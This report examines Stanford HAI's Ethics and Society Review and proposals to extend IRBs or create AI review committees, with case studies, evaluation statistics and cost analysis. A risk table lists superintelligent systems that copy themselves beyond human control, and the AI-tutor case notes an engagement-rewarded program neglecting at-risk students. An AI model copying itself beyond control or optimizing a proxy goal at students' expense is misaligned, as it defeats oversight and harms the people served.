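| Later changes | Researchers must amend the protocol if the design changes, and approval may expire | The founders planned a yearly check through the grant report |

The ESR's authority comes from an agreement with a funder, while the IRB's comes from federal regulation. The ESR's chairs can therefore revise their questions between grant rounds without waiting for a change in the law, but the funder could drop the review requirement.

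The ESR reviews harms that could occur after research leaves the lab, which the IRB does not cover. Privacy can come up in both reviews. For a new sensor, an IRB would protect the records of the people who test it, while the ESR would ask what happens to people whose employer later buys it.

Applicants have had trouble distinguishing the ESR's concerns from the IRB's. Some wrote ESR statements about keeping a robotic device from injuring people in a laboratory test, which was a matter for the IRB. Magnus recalls that a team working on wearable robots dealt thoroughly with every risk to its participants but did not consider the privacy problems the devices could cause in everyday use.

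The ESR's 2021–2022 panel consisted of seven faculty members and two staff members, all from Stanford. Unlike an IRB, it had no outside member. The founders called the absence of community stakeholders an obvious limitation. This matters more for the ESR than for most committees, because the panel has to anticipate harm to people with no connection to the university.

### The process in 2026

Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* gives the current terms. HAI expected to award about 25 one-year grants of up to $75,000 each, with applications due on August 18 and results in November. Proposals were limited to three pages, excluding references, and the third page was for the ESR statement. HAI said each proposal would receive both a scientific review and an ethics and society review. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* also required a one-page ESR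 statement and offered the same amounts.

In both years HAI listed the ESR's recommendation last among seven selection criteria, which also included novelty, intellectual merit and the team's credentials. This could make the panel more powerful than the founders intended. In the pilot, HAI chose projects on merit before the panel saw them, so a concern could delay a grant but did not count when projects competed for funding. If HAI now considers the recommendation when choosing projects, a worrying project could lose its place to a safer one. But HAI does not publish weights for its criteria, and this criterion may only be a formal reference to the old arrangement. The Stanford Daily, the student newspaper, has described the ESR as advisory and not meant to determine which proposals get funded.

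It is also unclear who checks that researchers keep the commitments in their ESR statements. HAI requires a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications within thirty days of the project's end, but does not list the commitments among the report's contents. The founders had planned to examine each project yearly through its grant report, which for a one-year grant would mean looking at the commitments only after the work was over.

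For its larger awards, HAI invites full proposals only after teams submit a letter of intent. Applicants for the *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant*, which offers up to $500,000 in the first year, describe the project's "risks and payoffs" in that letter but do not need to include an ESR statement at that stage.

### What has changed since 2020

The ESR was originally called the Ethics Review Board, and its first form contributed to the confusion with the IRB. Stanford HAI's *HAI Seed Grants 2020* told applicants to consider the autonomy and consent of the people supplying their data, which an IRB would normally handle. The chairs issued the current text, the *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, after working with more than 70 proposals. It tells applicants to leave out anything that affects participants directly, such as their pay or the privacy of their data, and to write about privacy, harms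 and wages after the research leaves the lab.

Another early problem was that researchers named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The founders wanted them to do something about it, so they added the requirement to describe mitigations, which was already in the 2020 seed-grant form. Under the revised instructions, applicants describe a risk, state a principle for reducing it and say what they will do in their own project, then repeat these steps for the next risk. This makes it harder to list several risks and address only one.

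Researchers also told the founders they wanted more help thinking through their projects, so the instructions include a table of common problems from earlier reviews, each with a sample principle and commitment. The categories are unrepresentative data, too few affected people involved in the design, dual use, and harm to particular groups. The list could encourage applicants to stop looking for other problems once they have filled in the familiar ones, but it also gives people with no training in ethics somewhere to start. The more recent template described in the NSF letter adds questions about whose interests a project leaves out and what could go wrong if the tool malfunctions.

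The panel's role has also shifted, at least as the chairs describe it. In 2020 they told applicants that the board was not a filter. They then found that panelists, as academics, naturally reviewed the work instead of coaching, and in the revised instructions they promise "a coach, not a reviewer." By 2024 panelists were commenting on whether the proposed mitigations were suitable, asking for missing details and pointing out further risks.

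Workload still limits the ESR's growth. Magnus thought reviewing 400 or 4,000 proposals would be very different from reviewing 35 or 40. By November 2024 the ESR had handled more than 160 proposals in total. It has also received requests for advice outside the grant process, according to The Stanford Daily. Quinn Waeiss, a former program director, has run a mock version of the review in a design course. The Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences at Stanford used to administer the ESR, which is now listed among the programs of Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society.

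### AI tutors

Six faculty members from computer science, education and psychology applied for one of HAI's larger grants to develop new AI tutors and test them online and in schools. In their ESR statement, they said the tools would help teachers have more impact and would teach on their own only where no human was available.

The panelists worried that schools might use the tutors to justify cutting teachers' jobs, and asked what in the design made the tutors more useful for assisting teachers than for replacing them. They also asked whose data the team would collect, because the tutors might work best for communities that were already well served.

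Their other question concerned the training goal. A program rewarded for keeping students engaged over a long period may do best by concentrating on students who are likely to stay anyway. It could then neglect students at high risk of dropping out, many of them from poorer families, even if nobody designed it to.

The researchers cited evidence that teaching was among the jobs AI was least likely to displace, and committed to designing the system for use with a teacher in the room. A team member who specialized in inclusive education would lead the work on representation, and the team would test whether the tutors worked for diverse groups. The researchers had no ready solution to the problem with the training goal, but said that solving it was one of the project's aims and that they would consult experts on educational equity throughout. The panel accepted these answers and passed the proposal.

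Some of the commitments were stronger than others. An outsider could check whether the system needed a teacher, but almost any consultation would fulfill the promise to consult experts. The founders had been trying to discourage arguments like the one about teachers' jobs, which used evidence to make the harm look unlikely without reducing it. A company that later copied the tutors could still remove the teacher.

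### Satellite-image models and surveillance

A seed-grant team from earth systems science and computer science wanted to build models that interpret images of the Earth's surface for work on sustainability. The researchers themselves pointed out that intelligence agencies or armies in authoritarian states could use the models for mass surveillance. They thought their project would add little to this danger, because such states could already collect the data to train their own models, and they promised to work only on sustainability. They also expected the models to work better in some places than others, so they committed to testing them worldwide, with a focus on Africa because similar models concentrated on America.

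The panelists were not convinced that naming a possible misuse helped prevent it. They noted that the team assumed malicious users would prefer other datasets to its own. They approved of pairing the model with a forensic one, presumably to help detect misuse, and suggested that the team find out how people in each area were already being watched and what the new models might change. But the panel did not require a reply, and the project went ahead.

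The team's argument is reasonable for a rich state with its own satellites and engineers. It is weaker for a poorer government that could not have built such a model but could download one. The team's two promises are also in tension, because a model that works as well in Africa as in America would better serve sustainability researchers there but be just as useful to a government that wanted to watch its own population. Limiting the team's research to sustainability would not restrict what other people did with the model. The panel saw this weakness but left the researchers to decide what to do.

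### Stress sensing at work

Researchers in medicine and electrical engineering proposed a noninvasive way to detect stress at work. They knew that oppressive employers or repressive governments might use it to monitor people, but they gave no specific safeguards in their statement, saying only that they would take users' privacy and control seriously.

This time the panel required the researchers to say which design features would address the risks, and one panelist referred them to earlier work on giving participants information about their own stress levels. After meeting with one of the chairs, the researchers wrote a reply that focused on protecting the data they would collect. They still had not said what they would do early in the research to address the risks that would arise once someone commercialized the technology. They then promised that every paper from the project would explain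 the privacy protections in their design and why they mattered. The panel considered this, together with the conversations, appropriate to the level of risk.

A promise to write about privacy is a modest safeguard. It might influence other engineers, especially if a prominent laboratory repeats the message, but an employer could still buy a sensor from a company that ignored it. The ESR's revised instructions give a stronger example for sensing projects, which is to run the algorithm and keep all the data on the user's own device, and to advocate for that approach in papers and talks. This design makes it harder for an employer to get the data, at least until someone builds a different version.

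Another team in the pilot, led by the civil engineer Sarah Billington, changed more of its research. It was designing buildings that sense and respond to their occupants' well-being. The panel feared that current or future employers in the building could use the system to monitor staff or push for productivity. The team had not thoroughly considered future employers. It began looking at new ways to combine and anonymize the data, and expanded its study of how people want their information used. At the panel's suggestion, Billington also started to argue for privacy-preserving research in talks.

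### The toxicity-prediction tool

In a later project, researchers proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. It could help chemists avoid dangerous substances, but someone could also use it to find them and cause harm. The applicants recognized this while working from the sample risks in the ESR's instructions. They offered to publicize the tool's intended uses and to set up oversight of how people used it.

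The panel did not think this was enough, because the tool would attract malicious users. A statement of intended use restrains well-meaning users, and monitoring works only while the developers control access. The panelists encouraged the team to develop more extensive protections but did not specify which ones.

The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. For this conclusion, the NSF letter cites *The Perils of Machine Learning in Designing New Chemicals and Materials* (Shankar and Zare, 2022), a letter to *Nature Machine Intelligence* that called for action after other scientists had shown that AI for drug discovery could be repurposed to design toxic molecules within hours. The researchers then voluntarily returned to the ESR for more help, but the ESR had no ready answer either.

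In Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025), Magnus said researchers had asked the panel how to reduce the potential for misuse but "had no idea of what to do." A group of scientists, ethicists and policy specialists examined guidelines from the World Health Organization, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also looked at methods such as red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. The group found a gap in the guidelines and set out to provide measures that researchers could use in their own projects.

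The result was a framework for biomedical AI, which Trotsyuk, Waeiss and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2024 as *Toward a framework for risk mitigation of potential misuse of artificial intelligence*. The paper's three examples were drug and chemical discovery; synthetic data, which can protect patients' privacy but also produce false or misleading findings; and sensors that monitor patients' health but could be used to spy on them. Levi, Satz and Magnus were co-authors, and Magnus said the ESR's organizers could now give the framework to HAI-funded projects with a potential for misuse.

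Trotsyuk and colleagues recommend building protections into the model, such as restricted access, audits of the underlying data for bias, and openness about how the model works and what data went into it. They also advise researchers to keep reviewing these measures as the project develops and to consult other people with a stake in it. Their framework includes protocols for stopping a project or user if the risks outweigh the benefits.

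Restricted access is the most useful of these for a toxicity tool. Auditing the data for bias addresses a different danger, and publishing details of how the model works could make it easier to copy. Restricting access has a drawback for university researchers, though, because other scientists need enough of the model to check and build on the results. The developers would have to decide who may use it and on what terms, and someone would have to enforce those terms after the grant ended.

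The ESR reviewed this project before the researchers built their tool. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) reports that most debate about protecting biological AI models concerns testing and built-in safeguards, which apply only once a model exists. It also reports that neither universities nor companies have binding requirements or a standard framework for reducing misuse of these models. It cites an analysis of more than 1,100 models, of which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse.

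## What Stanford's review has found and changed

The best evidence on whether the ESR changes research comes from its founders' evaluation of its first year. Just over half of the researchers who answered the founders' survey said the review had influenced their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Far fewer could name something they had changed. The founders also counted the risks that applicants and panelists raised. These counts are stronger evidence than the survey because they show how often panelists noticed a danger that applicants had left out.

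### The first-year survey and interviews

The pilot covered 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. The panel sent back all six large proposals and 10 of the seed proposals, three of them more than once, before supporting them all.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researcher on each of the 35 seed projects and got answers from 23 (66%). Sixteen researchers from 15 projects also gave 30- to 60-minute interviews between December 2020 and February 2021. Seven of these projects were in engineering, four in social science, two in earth science and two in medicine. Five of the 15 had gone through at least one revision. People from outside the ESR and HAI faculty conducted the interviews, and one of the founders, a dean with authority over some participants, did not analyze the data.

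The panel asked all six large projects for changes, but the founders did not survey them, so the results exclude teams such as the one building the AI tutors.

The same group published its findings in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Ethics and society review* (2021). The main results match those in the earlier preprint, but the paper adds confidence intervals to allow for chance in a small sample. Among the researchers, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design (interval 37% to 77%), and 100% were willing to submit future projects (interval 87% to 100%).

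These intervals are consistent with 15 of 26 respondents reporting an influence. They do not account for the possibility that people who did not answer the survey thought less of the review than those who did. If the leaders of all 12 projects that did not respond had felt no influence, the share reporting one would fall to about 40%.

The 100% figure includes researchers who would submit to the review again only if a grant required it. They made up 37% of those whose proposals had passed without revision, and the other 63% would submit voluntarily. Everyone who had been through a revision would return voluntarily, and 67% of them said the review had influenced their design. The Stanford Daily later applied both results to all 16 projects that the panel had sent back, but the survey had gone to researchers on only 10 of them, so both percentages are based on only a few people.

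### What the researchers changed

Only four of the 16 interviewees could name a concrete change to their research. One engineer, apparently from the project on buildings and well-being, was considering making privacy the main research question, with buildings as one application. Another interviewee had changed how the team worked with local experts, and a third had rethought privacy and the potential for dual use.

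Six more expected the review to shape their project but had barely started the work. Five saw no effect. The last said the panel's comments could have made a difference, but they concerned data the team had already collected. Adding the six who expected changes to the four who had made them gives 10 of 16, which is close to the survey's 58%. The survey figure therefore probably includes many people who expected changes but had not yet made them. The founders could have checked this by asking the same people again a year later, but they do not appear to have published a second round.

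The review had a clearer effect on what researchers thought about. Eight interviewees said it raised issues that were new to them, and six said it made them think further about issues they already had in mind. Almost none of them had been through a structured ethics review of this kind before. When asked what they meant by research ethics, only three mentioned anything beyond the IRB's concerns.

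Some changes happened before the panel had read anything. A psychologist learned of some ethical implications of the AI part of a joint project only when writing the statement led to a conversation with a co-investigator. An engineer described how a team spent two hours thinking up bad uses for its own technology, because it did not want the panel to catch it missing an obvious harm. A funder that could not afford a panel might get part of this benefit just by asking for a statement, though the engineer's team made the effort because it expected experts to read the result.

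Opinions of the panel's comments were more mixed. Several interviewees could not tell how serious the panel thought a problem was, and a medical researcher wanted help deciding whether a project's benefits outweighed its harms. Sharing the panel's confidential scores could have partly addressed this. After several rounds of correspondence, one engineer felt that the last reply was "busy work" because the panel's questions were never going to change the design.

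An earth scientist had a better experience. The panel asked how the project would share its sea level findings with nearby Indigenous communities. The researcher explained that living near an ice sheet did not mean a greater change in sea level, and the panelists accepted this and dropped the question. The researcher appreciated that they responded to an explanation instead of insisting on a completed form.

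In the survey, 73% of respondents, including everyone who had revised a proposal, agreed that the review had made public criticism of their project less likely. Researchers have good reason to value that, but a project that is easier to defend is not necessarily safer.

### The risks that applicants missed

Bernstein and colleagues also sorted the risks in the 35 seed proposals into 14 categories. They counted a panelist's concern only when the applicants had not named it in their statement. The table shows the number of projects in each of the main categories.

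| Issue | Raised by applicants | Added by panelists |
|---|---|---|
| Data, participants or users that do not represent the population | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for the IRB, such as consent and data security | 14 | 6 |
| Too little involvement of affected people in design or deployment | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |
| Privacy | 4 | 1 |
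| Errors by the tool or its user | 2 | 4 |

One member of the team sorted all the material, and a second checked a sample. Their agreement averaged 0.96 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two people agree perfectly. They therefore applied the categories in nearly the same way, but the score doesn't measure whether two panelists would notice the same risks.

Applicants or panelists identified some potential for misuse in up to 18 of the 35 projects, and applicants had overlooked it in nearly half of those. Applicants did worse on harm to particular groups. Panelists added this concern more often than applicants raised it, even though the form asked about such groups directly. Applicants were much better at spotting unrepresentative data, a familiar problem in machine learning.

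Panelists raised at least one new issue on 26 of the 35 projects. The panel sent back 10 projects, including eight of these 26. It passed the other 18 without revision, so those researchers were warned about something they had not considered but did not have to respond. Some of the warnings were presumably minor, and Bernstein and colleagues do not report what the researchers did about them.

The panel was better at finding problems than at solving them. Panelists suggested specific mitigations for six projects, referred researchers to earlier work in four cases, and proposed a collaborator in two. The later difficulty over the toxicity-prediction tool fits this pattern.

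There is no outside standard to check these counts against. The applicants and panelists all worked at one university and may have shared blind spots, as the founders acknowledged. A risk that neither group thought of would not appear in the counts.

### Misuse in later proposals

By November 2024 the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI's letter to the National Science Foundation. That averages just over 30 proposals a year, fewer than in the pilot.

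The ESR's staff sort every proposal and the panelists' comments on it by the risks raised. Bias came up in 80% of HAI's projects, motivated misuse in 61% and the worsening of existing inequalities in 60%. Loss of privacy came up in 45%, harm from errors in the tool or model in 34%, the exclusion of affected communities in 26% and mistakes by users in 23%.

The share for misuse is higher than in the first year, when about half of seed projects had a potential for dual use. AI systems may have become easier to misuse, and the letter names generative AI and surveillance as areas of particular concern. But the ESR's revised instructions also list dual use among the common problems, and applicants are more likely to mention a risk when the form lists it. The categories also changed. A social scientist interviewed in the first year worried that statements could become "template-y," and the 80%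 share for bias may partly be a result of applicants writing such statements.

Concerns about misuse also extend beyond criminals and hostile governments. Panelists reviewing a proposed AI tool to diagnose certain cancers raised the possibility that insurance companies would use it to deny coverage. They also feared that the tool would absorb and worsen existing racial and economic disparities in cancer care. Another team planned a language model to help teachers adapt lessons to individual students. The researchers themselves saw that it could produce poor material for struggling students and put teachers with little technical experience at a disadvantage.

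The staff also record the mitigations discussed in each review, but the letter gives figures only for risks. The 61% therefore shows how often someone worried about misuse, not how many of those projects left the review with an adequate safeguard.

### What nobody has measured

The founders interviewed and surveyed researchers only after the review and had no comparison group, so a researcher who reported thinking often about ethics might have done so anyway. They treated the evaluation as exploratory and fixed no hypotheses in advance. A few participants had applied to the program because of its ethics review, which probably made them more sympathetic to it than the average Stanford researcher.

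Everyone surveyed had also benefited from the process, since HAI and the panel had both backed their projects. The interviewers promised confidentiality but told participants that the team would report to HAI's executive committee, and some participants may have hoped for more HAI funding. Using outside interviewers reduced the pressure to be polite, but the founders still designed the questions and wrote up the answers.

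The seed program was in its eighth year in 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026), so HAI was already awarding these grants before the review began. Someone could therefore compare the papers from projects funded shortly before 2020 with those from projects funded shortly after. A simpler test would be to check whether researchers kept their promises. The stress-sensing team promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper, and the satellite team promised to test its models worldwide. Their publications would show whether they did, but nobody appears to have published either check.

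It would be much harder to measure whether the review has reduced harm, because the harm would often come from strangers years later. An evaluator would have to estimate what they would have done if the project had gone ahead unchanged. The founders expected to miss some dangers, such as a healthcare triage algorithm that turns out to have a racial bias after the panel has approved it. They suggested that the ESR might acknowledge such a failure in a short statement, but it does not appear to have published a record of any. According to Stanford's page on the review, its organizers are "always evaluating" whether it helps, but the page gives results only from the first year.

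The review also reaches only a small part of Stanford's research. In April 2026, HAI announced $2.17 million in seed grants for 29 of 272 applicant teams. In November it awarded seven larger grants totaling $3.5 million. That makes 36 projects in a year, compared with 41 in the pilot. Any of the 243 unsuccessful seed teams could still do their project with money from a funder that does not use the ESR.

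Those teams probably got no comments from the panel either. HAI now promises every proposal an ethics and society review, but reading all 272 would be several times the panel's usual annual workload. The seed grant announcement does not mention the ESR or what the panel asked of the winners.

### Cost and triage

The founders have not published a cost per proposal, but their description allows a rough estimate of the work. Each of the 41 proposals in the first year had two readers, which makes at least 82 readings, or five or six for each of the 15 panelists, plus written comments and a meeting. The chairs then corresponded with the researchers on 16 projects, sometimes over several rounds.

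Applicants wrote about a page, and some also had a week or two of correspondence. No interviewee wanted a shorter statement, and one feared that a tighter limit would be harder to write to. But nearly all said they would not have time to take part if the process became more burdensome. Some wanted more examples and training, although the founders noticed that many of the same people had not spent time on the existing materials.

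Bernstein and colleagues suggested that staff, postdoctoral researchers or graduate students could triage proposals first and pass only the riskier ones to faculty if there were 100 or 400 to review. They thought this would halve the number faculty had to read, because many grants carry no substantial ethical or social risk. Researchers whose proposals weren't passed on would still get written comments and could ask to talk to a faculty member. With 400 proposals, faculty would still have 200 to read, or about 27 each for a panel of 15 with two readers per proposal.

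The first-year results also suggest that triage would miss problems. Half of the 41 proposals is about 20, and the panel sent back 16, so junior readers would have had to pick out nearly all of those 16 from a short description. Faculty panelists also found new issues on most of the seed projects that passed, which staff would have had to spot alone. A graduate student may hesitate to tell a senior professor that a project is dangerous, so junior readers would need the panel's anonymity even more than faculty members do.

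The letter to the National Science Foundation suggests that large funders could add one or two people to an existing scientific merit panel instead of setting up a separate process. This would save meetings and administration, but the people responsible for thinking about harm would be a minority on a panel whose main job is to pick the best science.

### Whether two panels would agree

Based on the pilot, Bernstein and colleagues thought different panelists would probably show a similar level of concern about the same proposal, but they wanted a proper study of whether panelists would raise the same kinds of risk. The first-year records contain some signs of disagreement. On nine projects, only one of the two panelists had anything to add. At least one panelist was interested in vetoing several projects.

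Discussion would not necessarily solve this. Pier et al. (2017) studied peer review of grant proposals, which the National Institutes of Health uses to distribute most of its money. They found that after discussing a proposal, reviewers on the same panel agreed more, but different panels agreed less with each other. Much depended on how reviewers talked about scoring. The comparison with the ESR is imperfect because ESR panelists mostly write comments. But they also settle their norms through discussion, and a second panel could settle on stricter or looser ones.

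The founders could test this by giving the same statements to two separate panels. They have already made the task easier by giving new panelists past proposals and the panel's responses, and they planned broader guidelines to help panelists calibrate their comments.

### Adoption elsewhere

The founders wanted other universities to copy the ESR and offered to share its instructions, review procedures, rubrics and example cases. In January 2022, the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences presented the review as a model for other institutions in *A Model for Reducing the Societal Harms of Research*. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave the center money to expand the review.

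By the end of the pilot, Stanford researchers in fields beyond AI had asked about the process, including bioengineering, data science, sustainability and the study of elections. *Embedding Ethics in Learning and Innovation* (2023), a brochure on the university's ethics programs from its Ethics, Society, and Technology Hub, said that other Stanford programs and schools were exploring the ESR. But the totals in the 2024 letter are still for AI-related research, and the letter describes the review as a requirement for HAI grants.

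According to the brochure, several major technology companies were using the ESR as a model, and the European Commission's ethics service was among the organizations learning about it. The brochure names no other university. The ESR may have influenced reviews that go by other names, but there is no clear public example of another university that requires researchers to complete a similar process before it releases a grant.

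Part of the explanation may be that the ESR depends on a cooperative funder inside the university. A university whose computer scientists are funded mostly by federal and corporate grants would have to persuade those sponsors to wait, or find another point at which to require a review. It would also have to find faculty to do the reviewing. Bernstein and colleagues recognized that other universities would adopt the model only if it had substantial benefits and took a manageable effort to start.

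Bernstein and colleagues argued that a similar review would also protect companies' reputations and prepare them for future regulation. The Stanford brochure does not name the companies that used the ESR as a model, so it is unclear whether they adopted its power to delay funding or only its questions.

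## Proposals to widen the committees universities already have

Few universities have an internal funder like HAI that can hold back a grant until researchers complete a review. But nearly every American research university has an IRB, and those that work with engineered genetic material have a biosafety committee. Several proposals build on these committees. Some bioethicists want IRBs to weigh harm to society. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan 2019), published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, models a new AI committee on the biosafety committee. *Looking before we leap* (2022), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization that studies data and AI, recommends changes to how existing ethics boards work and to what funders and conferences ask of researchers.

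### Whether the clause already leaves room

The long-range effects clause says IRBs "should not" consider such effects, and specialists disagree about how strict that is. Doerr and Meeder (2022), in *Big Health Data Research and Group Harm*, report that some of their colleagues treat it as an absolute ban. Others think "should not" is weaker than "cannot" and would allow a board limited consideration of group harm. Still others set up boards that are free to consider long-range effects. Doerr and Meeder base this on their experience, conversations with colleagues and arguments at conferences. They called for a survey because little is known about what boards do.

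Elisa Hurley, who reads the regulations strictly, wrote in a post for PRIM&R that they clearly bar review boards from counting algorithmic bias and careless uses of AI as risks. In a second post, she asked whether it was time to revisit that framework. Universities have long accepted that someone might misuse research, partly in the name of academic freedom. Hurley thinks AI makes this harder to accept, because a model trained on records from an unequal society will reproduce the inequality, and often nobody can explain its decisions well enough to find the fault. She also argues that academic freedom is compatible with asking scientists to take some responsibility for the consequences of their research, since taxpayers fund much of it on the understanding that it will serve the public. She did not choose between deleting the clause that excludes these risks and creating new bodies like Stanford's.

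A commenter on the second post argued that IRBs already have the power they need. The rule requires them to weigh risks to subjects against the "importance of the knowledge" a study may produce, and the commenter thought this importance could be negative. Many board members would hesitate to approve a study so badly designed that it would probably mislead people. By the same logic, if people will foreseeably lose benefits or go to prison because of a study, the board should subtract that harm from the study's value.

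The clause leaves some room for this argument because it excludes long-range effects from the risks but does not mention the benefits. However, a board that followed the argument would be counting long-range effects when it assessed benefits, which the clause discourages when it assesses risks. HHS's former advisory committee also expected most IRBs to read the clause more strictly.

The same reader saw a risk in giving boards this freedom. A discussion at a PRIM&R meeting had shown that some IRB staff would regard research as harmful if it could support gun control. Since an IRB can stop a study, a board that judged social consequences could block research for political reasons.

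### The case for changing the rule

Doerr and Meeder suggest that the clause may come from researchers' fears that boards would block vital studies out of concern for the public good. Their evidence is indirect. They quote Albert Jonsen, who served on the commission whose reports in the 1970s led to the Common Rule. Jonsen called letting the good of the community justify research a "slippery slope", but he was discussing the principle of justice, not the clause. He seems to have worried that benefits to society would outweigh the protection of participants. That would be a reason to exclude social benefits from the calculation too, but the rule includes them.

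Chapman, Quinn and colleagues (2025), a group of bioethicists and medical researchers, made the most detailed recent proposal in *Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric Research*. They identified three parts of the rule to reconsider: how IRBs assess risks and benefits, what researchers must disclose when they ask for consent, and when a board may waive consent. They argued that researchers should systematically consider group harm when designing a study, IRBs should do so when reviewing it, and participants should hear about it before they agree to take part.

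Suppose a team wanted to train an algorithm on identifiable hospital records to decide which patients get extra care. Today, an IRB would check how the team protects the records and would probably waive consent. Under Chapman and colleagues' proposal, it would also ask whether the algorithm could disadvantage a group such as Black patients. If group harm also counted in the decision to waive consent, the team might have to contact thousands of patients. But a team that obtained the same records without identifiers would usually not count as studying human subjects, so it could build the same algorithm without IRB review. Changing the clause would therefore affect only the AI projects that IRBs already review.

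Consent would not help much either. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues point out in *Looking Beyond the IRB* (2025) that people cannot opt out of group harm. A patient who refuses to take part will still face the finished algorithm if enough similar patients agree. The researchers would also have to decide which groups to warn. Doerr and Meeder note that an analysis can place people in a group they do not identify with, so those people might not recognize a warning meant for them.

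One legal objection to the proposal, mentioned in Bioethics Today's *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, is that the clause puts biased applications of research data outside an IRB's authority. The journal that published the proposal by Chapman and colleagues also published a defense of the clause, *Research and Reasons* (2025). The government could rewrite its regulation, but HHS is currently considering whether to reduce review. Universities have more freedom with research that receives no federal money, although Doerr and Meeder report that Maryland and New York require research institutions to apply the Common Rule to that work too.

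Others doubt that IRBs could do the job. Waeiss and colleagues describe IRBs as already overburdened and short of resources, with poorly trained members who are sometimes unfamiliar with the regulations they apply. They add that there is still no strong evidence that complying with IRBs protects even participants. *Governing AI-driven health research* (2021) instead recommends ways to adapt IRBs to AI in health research. *The Need for IRB Leadership to Address the New Ethical Challenges* urges IRBs to assess how research with portable brain scanners, which rely on AI, affects society.

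Doerr and Meeder would not want boards to reject every study that might harm a group. They expect the possible harm to outweigh the benefit only in rare cases, and they warn against paternalism. Such restraint would limit the political danger but not remove it, because board members would still have to agree on when the harm outweighed the benefit.

The proposal has not changed the regulation. In *Wanted, but Elusive* (2025), a reply to 15 published commentaries, Chapman and co-authors said their main goal had been to start a discussion about what, if anything, should be done.

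### What IRBs have adopted instead

Many IRBs have changed how they review AI studies without extending their review to harm to society as a whole. In *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) describe a framework they developed in 2024 and then presented at more than 28 universities, medical centers and conferences. They report that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted it. The University of Washington, for example, has a detailed rubric based on it.

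The framework divides a project into three stages. In the first, the program learns from existing data and nobody uses its output. In the second, people test and rate the output, but it must not influence any real decision. In the third, the program affects what happens to people, for instance when school counselors act on its prediction that a student is at risk of suicide. Review gets stricter at each stage. Researchers must also say at the start what the program is for, who will use it, where, and which decisions it must not make. By the third stage, they need plans for overriding the program, monitoring it and eventually shutting it down.

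Eto and colleagues would bring some downstream harm into an IRB's review by having boards look for bias across demographic groups and for uses that go beyond the original purpose. But the review is still about research on human subjects, and when an institution moves the program into ordinary use, responsibility passes from the IRB to whoever governs the program there. A team that trains a model on public data and posts it online may never reach the third stage, because people outside the team put the model to use.

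The framework reduces boards' work by asking for documents only when a project needs them. Its developers report that reviewers feel more confident, based on comments from people who attended their presentations. They have not shown that it changes boards' decisions or protects people better. They criticize a rival set of questions, tested at the Department of Veterans Affairs, for the same weakness.

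### An AI committee modeled on biosafety

Biosafety committees grew out of a moratorium on genetic engineering that scientists themselves called for in the 1970s. The committees sort organisms and toxins into four risk groups by how much harm they can do and whether prevention or treatment exists. Jordan thought these committees were a better model for AI than the IRB because they were designed for uncertain science and could refer dangerous projects to a national body. They also covered some dual-use research.

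Under Jordan's design, a university would set up an AI research committee alongside its IRB and register it with the federal government. The committee would consider risks to human well-being, animals, the environment and national security. It would not judge research methods or the overall value of AI. Projects would fall into four groups:

| Risk group | Possible effect | Example | Usual review |
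|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No threat to people's welfare or ability to make decisions | Software that adjusts a game to the player | Notify the committee before starting |
| 2 | Limited interference if nobody takes precautions in time | Autocorrect that weakens people's writing | Committee approval before starting |
| 3 | Significant interference, so researchers should develop countermeasures alongside the system | AI that people bond with emotionally | Local committee, plus federal advice or review |
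| 4 | Irreparable interference, with countermeasures a distant prospect | Superintelligent systems that copy themselves beyond human control | Local and federal review |

Robots and other autonomous systems have a parallel scale, which starts with robot vacuum cleaners and ends with fully autonomous humanoids.

The committee would have at least seven members with expertise in designing and programming AI, including at least one from outside the university. Jordan also wanted someone to speak for the AI systems as they became more capable, much as veterinarians speak for laboratory animals. According to Jordan, biosafety committees need only five members, but two of them must be outsiders. The AI committee would therefore require a smaller share of outsiders, and it would not require anyone with training in ethics, law or social science.

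The 2017 face-photograph study would have had to go through this committee, even though it probably had no human subjects. Wang and Kosinski would have had to make a dual-use declaration and fill in a form describing their program, its expected risks and benefits, and their plans for publishing the results. The committee could then have considered the risk to a person in another country whose picture the police run through a copy of the program.

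The study's risk group is harder to decide. A program that helps a government find gay people could significantly harm their welfare, which suggests group 3. Countermeasures are also hard to imagine, because people cannot easily hide their faces, which could suggest group 4. But Jordan's review table also sorts projects by activity, and a test on existing photographs, with no human interaction, most resembles the proof-of-concept work in group 2. If the study belongs in group 2, the local committee could approve it alone.

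The dual-use rule would not clearly settle this case either. It applies to the "explicit development" of systems designed to surveil or constrain people, and Wang and Kosinski presented their program partly as a warning. If the committee chose group 3, it would send the study to a federal committee for advice or review. That federal committee would have to be created first, and Jordan says Congress would need to authorize it. A university could set up the local committee on its own, since the long-range effects clause binds only IRBs, but it would have no federal committee to send its hardest cases to.

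The federal model was also changing. For years a national committee had held public hearings on genetic engineering projects that raised unusual concerns. In April 2019, six months before Jordan's design appeared, the National Institutes of Health revised its guidelines and turned the committee into a forum for broader discussion.

Workload may be a larger obstacle than the law. Autocorrect is in group 2, so a student who wanted to build a better version might need the committee's approval first. Even a group 1 project would require a notice. In September 2019 there were 1,362 registered biosafety committees and 11,913 registered IRBs, and AI research now takes place in far more departments than genetic engineering does. The design exempts teaching demonstrations and the purchase of commercial AI to study its characteristics. The second exemption covers much more research than it did in 2019,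 because many projects now begin with a commercial language model. Some of these projects study how to misuse the model.

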